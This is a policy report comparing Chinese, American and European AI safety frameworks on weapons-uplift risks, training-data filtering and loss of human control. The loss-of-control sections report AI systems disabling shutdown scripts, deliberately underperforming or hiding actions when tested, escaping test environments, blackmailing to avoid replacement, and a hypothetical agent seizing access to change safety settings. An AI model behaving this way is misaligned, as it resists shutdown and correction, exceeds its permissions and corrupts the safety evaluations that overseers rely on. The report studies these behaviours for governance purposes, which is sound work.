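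Only Google DeepMind gave harmful manipulation its own category. Anthropic consulted experts on highly persuasive models and decided the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. The Code would still require a signatory in that position to assess manipulation. The institute found no published safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

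### Seven other countries

The other national texts are mostly organized around principles or good practices, with risks given as reasons for them. The table covers the editions and dates from the earlier comparison of documents. "Catastrophic" here means weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, or harm on a similar scale.

| Country | How the text sorts risks or measures | Catastrophic risks |
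|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Nine areas of action for generative AI; for agents, harmful outcomes such as mistaken or unauthorised actions and data breaches | No separate category; calls for research on aligning models with human intentions |
| Japan | Ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and fair competition | Yes, for advanced systems, through the G7's Hiroshima Process code, which covers CBRN weapons and models that copy themselves |
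| South Korea | "High-impact" uses in listed fields such as health, energy, hiring and loans; separate duties for generative AI and for very large models | Not by name; developers of very large models must manage risks across the lifecycle |
| UK | Five principles that existing regulators apply in their own sectors | Yes, briefly: existential risk from artificial general intelligence, and biosecurity |
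| Australia | Six practices for organisations, from assigning accountability to maintaining human control | No; mainly harm to people, groups and businesses |
| India | Six categories: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and national security | Yes: loss of control has its own category |
| Canada | Six principles for advanced generative systems, including safety, fairness and human oversight | No; mainly deception, bias, privacy and malicious use in general |

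Japan, the UK and India all name catastrophic risks, but in different ways. Japan borrows a detailed list from an international code and applies it only to developers of the most advanced systems. The British white paper describes catastrophic risks as unlikely but severe, and leaves central government to monitor them because no sector regulator would naturally be responsible. This is a weakness of classifying risks by sector. Al-Maamari reports a similar concern from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the approach may leave gaps for advanced AI. India's guidelines include loss of control in a short, general list with discrimination and opaque decisions, so it is prominent but not described in detail.

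South Korea's law is closest to the EU's because it combines a list of sensitive uses with separate duties for very large models. The Australian and Canadian texts mostly concern harms that a bank, shop or software company could cause in its ordinary business, because they are written for such companies. A retailer choosing a customer service chatbot has little use for guidance on pathogens, and a government can work on catastrophic risks through other bodies, as Canada does through its AI safety institute.

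### Which risks governance documents cover most

A dozen prominent frameworks may not represent what governments usually write about. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that keeps a large database of AI risks, has tried to measure this across more documents. It works with CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, whose AGORA archive collects AI laws, standards and similar documents, including bills that never passed.

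In a pilot study, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) matched more than 950 of these documents to a single list of risks. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the documents, which they chose after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) project increased the total to over 1,000.

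The list has 24 risks in seven domains. Each document scores 1 for a risk it doesn't mention, 2 for one it mentions briefly, and 3 for one it addresses with concrete measures and clear procedures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found the widest coverage for security weaknesses in AI systems, failures of governance, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. AI welfare had the least coverage, and the next lowest were risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

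Most of the archive is American, so these results are weak evidence about the world as a whole. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying only US federal documents. They covered 684 enacted or proposed documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows some of their counts.

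| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
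| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Federal documents were about three times as likely to mention dangerous capabilities as to mention an AI with goals of its own. For every risk, including those mentioned most often, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it contained detailed measures.

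Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts. The experts' median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but in every risk domain, fewer than 30% of the relevant documents mentioned that sector. AGORA usually leaves out general laws, many of which apply to banks, so this doesn't prove that American banks escape regulation. The study also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order.

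The model also misclassifies some documents. MIT's researchers found that it tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document merely contains governance-related language. Nearly every document in such an archive contains that language, so the figure for governance failure is probably the least reliable. The figures at the bottom of the table are more reliable, because overcounting can't explain why the model found only nine documents on interacting AI systems.

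*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) used a smaller and more international sample. It scored 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and Anthropic's safety policy, against 29 risks. The scale ran from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement, and the average was 0.64. The scale pulls the average down, because a voluntary framework can hardly reach 3 and a document on one subject scores 0 on most others. Franklin also worked alone, so the scores depend on one person's judgement. Still, his finding that economic and societal risks are almost entirely unaddressed agrees with the MIT group's results on a very different sample.

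The gap on interacting AI systems may be partly due to the age of the documents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue for auditors that its developers matched to 18 outside frameworks, attributes a similar gap to the fact that major regulations predate the widespread use of agents. Singapore's framework for agents came out in January 2026 and Framework 3.0 in September, so the American study, whose coverage ended on 20 January, captured little of the recent attention to the subject.

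## What do the frameworks say about AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons?

The Chinese, American and European frameworks all say that an AI model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but they differ on what developers should do about it. TC260 treats weapons-related knowledge itself as the hazard and tells developers to keep it out of the training data. NIST and the EU Code focus more on uplift, the extra ability that a person gets from the model. A model that has memorised an old chemistry textbook could break TC260's rule without giving anyone uplift, because the same information is available in a library.

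### The provisions

In Framework 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is close to an uplift argument, but the main remedy concerned data. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) highlights the rule that developers must not train models on sensitive data from these fields. TC260 also wanted developers to improve how they trace the end use of their systems.

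Framework 2.0 renamed the risk "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons. "Control" here means control over who has the knowledge, not operators' control of an AI system. According to China Daily, TC260 explained that developers often train models on broad datasets that may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment by the Chinese government that modern training inevitably takes in such knowledge. TC260 adds that terrorists might obtain it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. The remedy is again to exclude sensitive data from training, but this doesn't prevent a model from looking up sensitive documents later.

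TC260's list is unusual in including missiles, since the Western abbreviation CBRN covers weapons materials but not the means of delivery. China's export-control rules have long grouped nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology together, and TC260 probably took its list from there. TC260's list also omits radiological weapons, such as a conventional bomb that scatters radioactive material.

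In the general principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 calls for research into consensus rules on catastrophic AI risks and for prompt action against risks to human survival, but it does not name any weapon. The weapons clauses above come from earlier documents, dated 2024 and 2025. According to CCTV News (央视新闻), version 3.0 adds a ban on certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models, which puts some responsibility on users as well as developers.

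Other Chinese institutions have addressed the subject. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes a government white paper on arms control as apparently the first central government policy document to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. In September 2026, a few days before version 3.0 came out, Concordia AI reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), by scholars at Tsinghua University, examines how terrorist organisations and international criminal groups might misuse advanced models, drawing partly on talks with the Brookings Institution in Munich.

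NIST's Generative AI Profile is less certain how large the danger is. It notes that much of the information on CBRN weapons is already public, and that studies available in 2024 had found little benefit from language models beyond ordinary web searches. It argues that a model could greatly help malicious people who lack information, but may help much less if they lack laboratory skill, equipment or materials. It also points to biological design tools, specialised systems trained on scientific data, which could offer design help that a chatbot can't.

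The NIST profile recommends that developers write a test plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities before they build highly capable models. It also asks them to assess whether their training data contains CBRN information. Like TC260, NIST addresses training data, but it does not tell developers to remove all the CBRN information they find.

The method in Draft AI 800-1 compares a model with existing tools to assess its "marginal risk", the risk that the model adds to what a malicious actor could already do without it. The second draft has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

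Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is one of the four risks that every signatory to the EU Code must assess. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks. A model might significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, for example by teaching a beginner to make a known poison, or significantly increase the damage they could do, for example by helping an expert make a known weapon more destructive. Testing how much a model helps beginners doesn't show how dangerous it could be in the hands of experts.

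| Text | Weapons | Nature of the concern | Main instructions to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles | Non-experts need less skill | Exclude sensitive training data; trace end use |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | The same | Knowledge spreads beyond control, including through retrieval | Exclude sensitive training data |
| Generative AI Profile (2024) | CBRN and other dangerous materials | Easier access to information and design help | Plan tests before building highly capable models; check training data |
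| AI 800-1 (second draft, 2025) | Chemical and biological, in an appendix | What the model adds to existing means | Estimate marginal risk and manage it before release |
| EU Code (2025) | CBRN | Lower barriers or greater damage, from attacks or accidents | Always assess; use safeguards that withstand attack |

Of the other texts, Japan's is closest to the EU's because it draws on the Hiroshima Process code, which also refers to lower barriers to weapons development. The two ISO/IEC standards are general procedures and don't single out weapons.

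### Measuring uplift

An uplift trial compares two groups attempting the same task. One group has the model and ordinary tools, and the control group has only the ordinary tools. If the success rate is *p₁* with the model and *p₀* without it, researchers can report uplift as a difference, *p₁ − p₀*, or as a ratio, *p₁/p₀*. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average and the control group 25%, a difference of 38 percentage points and a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and released the model with them.

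Neither number measures the risk to the public. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year try to carry out a mass attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. On average, one attack would succeed per century. A model that quadruples each person's chance would make that one every 25 years. This is a large increase in the risk to the public, but each person's chance rises by only 3 in 100,000, which is far too small for any trial to detect. Researchers therefore have to test easier, harmless tasks and infer from the results how much a model would help with a real attack.

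The choice of task can change the answer completely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 novices tasks that resemble steps in virology research. In the group with language models, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the group with only the internet.

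With so few successes, the trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the model group, and a gain of 6 points would have nearly doubled the success rate. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

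Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found far more uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with models also beat experts, who had used only the internet, on three of the four tests with expert results.

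Together, the trials suggest that 2025 models helped beginners much more with knowledge than with laboratory work. This supports NIST's point that the effect depends on what is holding people back. But developers have since released much stronger models, and the laboratory result is weak evidence of how much those would help. Such trials take months, so the models they test are usually out of date by the time the results are published.

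The choice of baseline is also a problem, as OpenAI's researchers found when they assessed the company's open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and let it browse the web. The resulting model was weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and at most slightly stronger than other companies' open-weight models. OpenAI decided to release the gpt-oss weights partly because of this finding.

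This argument is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in a row each add 10% to what a malicious person can do, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, while the total rises to about 2.6 times its original level. A developer could avoid this by comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with what is available now.

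### Keeping weapons knowledge out of the training data

TC260's remedy needs no trials with human participants. It is also attractive for open-weight models, because users who undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests still can't extract knowledge the model never acquired. TC260 first recommended this remedy in 2024, when there was little public evidence on whether it worked.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge,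 and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried, as an attacker might, to teach the models what the filter had removed, using up to 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But they weren't invulnerable, and an attacker with enough data and computing power could presumably train them for longer than the researchers did.

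These were small models, and a larger one might piece together the missing knowledge from the remaining data. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers some reassurance. It used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. The method became more effective as the models grew, and the largest filtered model performed on medicine like one trained with 7,000 times less computing power. But that model was still far smaller than today's leading ones, and weapons knowledge may be harder to separate from the rest of science than medicine is.

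Anthropic reported a smaller effect from its own 2025 experiment. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful CBRN knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, so a good deal of the knowledge remained.

The results are less encouraging for models that work on genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, trained it further on the kind of data its developers had withheld, which restored some of the missing predictive ability. The recovery was limited, and on one test relevant to misuse the model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, other people could also get the data the researchers used.

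Critics of filtering object that a model with web search can look up the information removed from its training data. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments support this objection. Filtered models could use the missing information when researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Agents make the problem worse because they can search repeatedly and combine what they find. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that advanced systems may also help users restore capabilities that a developer filtered out.

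Defenders of filtering reply that searching leaves a record, so a company that runs the model on its own servers can block certain sites and look for suspicious patterns. They add that the user still has to find the right documents, and that a model without background knowledge is bad at judging which ones are right or what they leave out. O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one of several safeguards, and tested it alongside methods that disrupt a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

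The reply about monitoring fails for open-weight models, because users run them privately and choose the search tool. Filtering still makes misuse slower and more laborious. That makes it worth doing, since it takes little effort, but it falls well short of what TC260's phrase "ensure exclusion" suggests. A developer who has filtered the data still needs to measure the uplift the finished model provides with a search engine attached.

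### An open-weight biology model under the three approaches

A hypothetical company has designed a language model to help laboratories plan vaccine research. It will have 30 billion parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens, including a large collection of biology papers. The company wants to publish the weights so universities can run the model themselves.

Under the Chinese provisions of 2024 and 2025, a company's most important decision comes before training, when it has to remove sensitive data on biological weapons. TC260 gives no test for what is sensitive, and research on dangerous viruses overlaps heavily with vaccine research, so a strict filter would remove papers that the company's customers need. If the company starts from someone else's open model, Framework 2.0 also calls for a stronger assessment of the flaws it might inherit. Version 1.0 recommends tracing end use, which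 is practically impossible once strangers have downloaded the weights. The provisions don't require the company to measure uplift.

A company following NIST's voluntary guidance would first describe who might misuse its model and what obstacles those people face, then decide how much added risk would be too much. It would test the model against a baseline of search engines and existing open models. Because users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights, the company should also test a version without them, and one with further training in biology. If the added risk is too high, it can filter the training data and train again, or keep the weights and offer access through its own servers. It has to do this before release because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

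The company would probably have no duties under the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter unless the Commission designated the model individually. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk only when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²), or 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the threshold.

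A version with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would come to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold. If the company had signed the Code, it would have to assess the CBRN risk, and the Code lists human uplift studies as one possible method. It would need safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as further training by users, taking into account its plan to publish the weights. It would also have to send the AI Office a report justifying its conclusion that the risk is acceptable. But GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between companies.

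If the company built a model that only reads and writes genetic code, the Code probably wouldn't apply, whatever the model's size, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally count a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video. Yet safeguards are scarcest among specialised tools. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the scientific report of that name, states that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open-source. Only 3% of 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards. TC260's data rule has no size limit and would cover such a tool, and NIST's profile at least mentions the category.

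The company also has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing a model in tiers, with the developer widening access as it shows that doing so is safe. The vaccine company could give the weights to a few vetted laboratories, pay outside specialists to attack the safeguards, and publish more widely only if the safeguards held. Vetted access would also let the company keep the virology papers that a filter would remove, though it would have to trust each laboratory to protect the weights from theft.

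## What do the frameworks say about losing human control of AI?

TC260 uses "loss of control" for everything from a faulty robot arm to the permanent end of human authority over machines. The EU Code defines the term by what people can still do with a model, and NIST barely mentions it.

### Three meanings of the term

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, also describes a skidding car. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found no established definition specific to AI in the Chinese literature. The center's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) describes two sides of the word's general meaning: a thing stops working according to rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The first can happen without the second, since an operator may still be able to shut down a machine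 that is misbehaving badly.

The provisions are easier to compare with three meanings in mind. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run its pumps.

- Malfunction: a software fault makes the agent set the wrong pressure. The engineers switch to manual operation.
- Exceeding authority: the company tells the agent to cut its electricity bill. The safety settings limit the savings, so the agent gives itself access to them and changes them, although nobody allowed it to. The engineers notice an hour later and take the access away.
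- Permanent loss of human control: AI systems run so much, and resist correction so well, that nobody can take control back, at the water company or anywhere else.

Testing and spare equipment help against malfunctions, and tight permissions help against agents that exceed their authority. Nobody has shown that these measures would control a system far more capable than its operators. A framework that uses "loss of control" for all three problems can therefore seem to address a threat to humanity when its measures only address faults.

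Experts would also disagree about the agent that changed the safety settings. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, uses "loss of control" only when an operator can no longer prevent or limit the bad outcome. Under this definition, the water company never lost control, because its engineers stepped in. But IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists unauthorised acquisition of resources among the warning signs, along with attempts to avoid shutdown.

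Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree, depending on how severe it is and how long it lasts. This puts the water company near the mild end of the scale. The idea is still unsettled enough that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, re-examine what control is.

### China: from self-aware machines to models that refuse instructions

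In Framework 1.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times calls this the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework. Developers could do little with the scenario in 2024 because there was no accepted test for self-awareness.

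TC260 kept the scenario in Framework 2.0 but changed how it begins. AI might make a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence and then start "vying with humanity for control", in the English wording quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the new general principle on preventing loss of control was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival.

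Sheehan and Singer note that Version 2.0 also has a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which calls for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. TC260 suggested circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker would presumably stop a system automatically, for example when an agent makes more than 50 payments in a minute, while one-click control leaves the decision to a person.

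These measures are better suited to the water company than to TC260's own scenario. An emergency stop works if the system doesn't interfere with it and runs where the operator thinks it does. An AI that had already copied itself to other computers would keep running after someone pressed the button. The measures could still prevent the scenario if people used them before the copying began.

TC260's Framework 3.0 treats much of this behaviour as a present risk. Framework 1.0 placed acquiring outside resources without permission in a distant future, but 3.0 lists it under unexpected model behaviour, alongside deceiving testers and refusing users' instructions. The behaviour in this entry requires only a goal and an obstacle, as with the agent at the water company, and not self-awareness.

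A box beside the entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control and interrupt AI systems and to trust safety test results.

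The box also mentions models that broke out of test environments and entered other people's real systems. The first thematic brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI was about a case of this kind involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of a British government test environment.

TC260's account of self-improvement has changed in a similar way. Version 2.0 described a sudden "leap" that might happen one day, while the preface to version 3.0 describes a gradual acceleration that has already begun. Regulators would have almost no warning of a sudden leap, but they can measure an acceleration and decide in advance how much to accept. TC260 calls for vigilance but sets no such limit in the preface.

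The loss-of-control principle now begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control and ends with keeping AI under human control at all times, so it covers everything from an office assistant with too many permissions to risks to humanity's future. Much of its wording comes from President Xi Jinping, who called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives the passage in English, and TC260's principle has the same items in the same order. Xi's wording gives the principle political weight, but makes it weaker evidence of what TC260's technical experts think.

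Chinese regulators had already used the term in a more everyday sense, to cover malfunctions and agents that exceed their authority. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents that list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

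### The EU Code: what a model can do and what it tends to do

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under the lead of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists the possible origins as a mismatch with human intentions or values, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, self-replication, and a model improving itself or building other models, but does not include consciousness.

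The word "reliably" sets a high standard. If a model obeys a shutdown command 93 times out of 100, people can usually shut it down, but few engineers would accept an emergency stop that failed that often. The definition doesn't say how long the loss of control must last, so it can cover a loss that lasts an hour or a permanent one. Small incidents are excluded only because they don't meet the legal definition of a systemic risk.

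The Code's lists of possible sources tell signatories where to look for this risk. Several of the listed capabilities bear directly on control:

- working autonomously and planning far ahead
- reasoning about itself, including noticing that it is being evaluated
- evading human oversight
- copying or improving itself, or changing the software environment it runs in
- automating AI research

The propensities include misalignment with human intent or values, power-seeking, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, also highlights "lawlessness", which in the Code means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have.

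Companies test for capabilities and propensities in different ways. To find out whether its model *can* evade oversight, the water company's supplier could order the model to switch off a monitoring program and see whether it succeeds. To find out whether the model *tends* to evade oversight, the supplier would give it an ordinary task that the monitor slows down, without mentioning the monitor, and see whether the model interferes with it. A model might succeed every time in the first test and never touch the monitor in the second. The supplier would then have a capable model with no sign of a dangerous tendency, and would have to judge how far to trust the second result.

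A supplier should trust its test results less if the model can recognise tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would disable its monitor in 10% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 95% of the time. In 200 test tasks, the supplier should expect to see the behaviour about once (200 × 5% × 10%), and might conclude that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 10%. The Code therefore asks signatories to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. TC260's warning about the validity of safety tests concerns the same problem, so the Chinese and European texts agree closely on this point.

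The risk also depends on access, because a model that is able and inclined to change safety settings does no damage if it isn't connected to them. A signatory of the Code considers ability, inclination and access in one assessment, while a Chinese company has to combine entries from several parts of Framework 3.0 to do the same.

### NIST and the other frameworks

The passages in AI RMF 1.0 that come closest to addressing loss of control are about switching systems off. NIST says that practical approaches to safety often include the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its intended function. Under Manage, it also asks organisations to decide who is responsible for overriding or deactivating such a system, and to have the means ready. This guidance would be useful to an operator such as a water company, but NIST wrote it with malfunctions in mind, and it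 doesn't cover a system that works around the off switch.

NIST deliberately left out an entry on loss of control from its Generative AI Profile. It limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence in 2024, and excluded speculative ones that might come with more advanced systems. The rule was sensible, but researchers have since observed models interfering with their own shutdown in experiments, so at least that behaviour now meets NIST's condition.

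NIST's 2026 work on agents addresses some ways of losing control of AI, but not humanity losing control permanently. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents. The request was mostly about attackers, but it also mentioned models that pursue the wrong objectives without any attacker. An initiative on agent standards followed in February. Another NIST project addresses the problem of agents exceeding their authority, by dealing with how agents identify themselves and what they have permission to do.

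American legislators have addressed loss of control more directly than NIST. Stix and colleagues name two texts that do so: California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Under the California law, signed in 2025, a model escaping the control of its developer or user is one of the events that can make a risk catastrophic, if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage.

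Among the other countries, Japan has the most specific wording, because the Hiroshima Process code covers models that copy themselves or train other models. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 don't single out loss of control, but in 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems (TS 8200), which covers topics such as handing control from a machine to a person.

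| Text | What it describes | Meaning it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | A future, self-aware AI that competes with humans for control | Permanent loss |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | The same after a sudden leap in intelligence; emergency stops | Permanent loss, though the stops suit the other two |
| Chinese guidelines on agents (May 2026) | "Operational loss of control" | Malfunction, exceeding authority |
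| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Models that take permissions, deceive evaluators or refuse instructions; AI outside human control | All three |
| EU Code (2025) | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Exceeding authority, permanent loss |
| AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | Systems that depart from their intended function | Malfunction |
| Generative AI Profile (2024) | No entry | None |
| Singapore's framework for agents (2026) | Mistaken or unauthorised actions | Malfunction, exceeding authority |

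### How much priority does the risk deserve?

Chinese institutions disagree about how high to rank loss of control among AI risks. The clearest case for a low ranking comes from a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to AI Safety in China, it gave "medium-low priority" to loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). It rated the severity as very high, but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology as low. It gave medium priority to chatbot data leaks in certain industries because they were common, though less severe.

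This approach has some merit, because a company's safety staff can fix a data leak this month, while few of them could do anything about an AI system that doesn't exist yet. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, so it wasn't dismissing the risk.

CAICT's method ranks harms by when they are likely to happen, but preparations may have to start much sooner. If reliable shutdown methods take five years to develop and the danger is six years away, the work is already urgent even though the near-term likelihood is close to zero. The ranking also depends on an estimate of likelihood that nobody can make with much confidence. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT similarly concedes that the probability of AI's use in chemical and biological weapons is hard to calculate.

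CAICT's January report describes a worldwide turn from broad risks to the practical ones that hinder the use of AI in industry. One of its examples is the renaming of the British AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. But the report also covers experiments in which models resisted control. In one, by the research group Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to try to avoid being replaced in 84% of runs.

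Both experiments used artificial situations, and Anthropic's deliberately left the model few options besides blackmail and acceptance. They are therefore poor evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use, but much better evidence that training doesn't reliably produce models that accept being switched off. How worrying this is depends on whether these failures are bugs that developers will fix as models improve, or early versions of a problem that gets harder to fix as models become better at hiding it. The 2025 rankings are based on the first view. Framework 3.0 leans towards the second, since TC260 expects the problems to grow with models' autonomy.

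Other Chinese experts wanted stronger action even before the incidents of 2026. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. He wanted strict conditions on using this power, and admitted that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed a general AI law. An expert report for the World Internet Conference, a forum the CAC organises, called for international emergency procedures that could halt dangerous experiments, but official summaries of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI.

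The subject reached the highest political level in July 2026, when Xi said in a speech that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, collected this and earlier statements to show that China is willing to cooperate. It chose favourable quotations, so its collection can't show how the leadership weighs the risk against growth. Framework 3.0 is more explicit about this, as its general principles call innovation and development the "first priority" in the same sentence as the need to prevent risks.

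Sheehan and Singer still offer a reason to think the concern is sincere. An AI outside human control would also be outside the Communist Party's control, and the party has rarely been comfortable with that. It could have this motive without believing that AI might cause human extinction. The motive would also lead the party to favour measures that keep AI obedient to the state, which wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else.

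Chinese officials are much less receptive to warnings from abroad that call for slowing down. Beijing has dismissed some of these warnings as "fearmongering" and sees them as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke. Channel NewsAsia reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate is more about whether it threatens humanity. That contrast fits American researchers better than their government. The Straits Times has reported that President Trump dismissed talk of doom to protect his country's lead over China.

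Each government can thus accept that the risk exists and still refuse to slow down because it is racing the other. Thorbecke argues that both countries should slow the race and set up direct channels for their companies and researchers to share safety information. The channels look easier to agree on than the slowdown, because a company can report that its model resisted shutdown without falling behind.

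## How do they decide how serious a risk is, and when it is too high?

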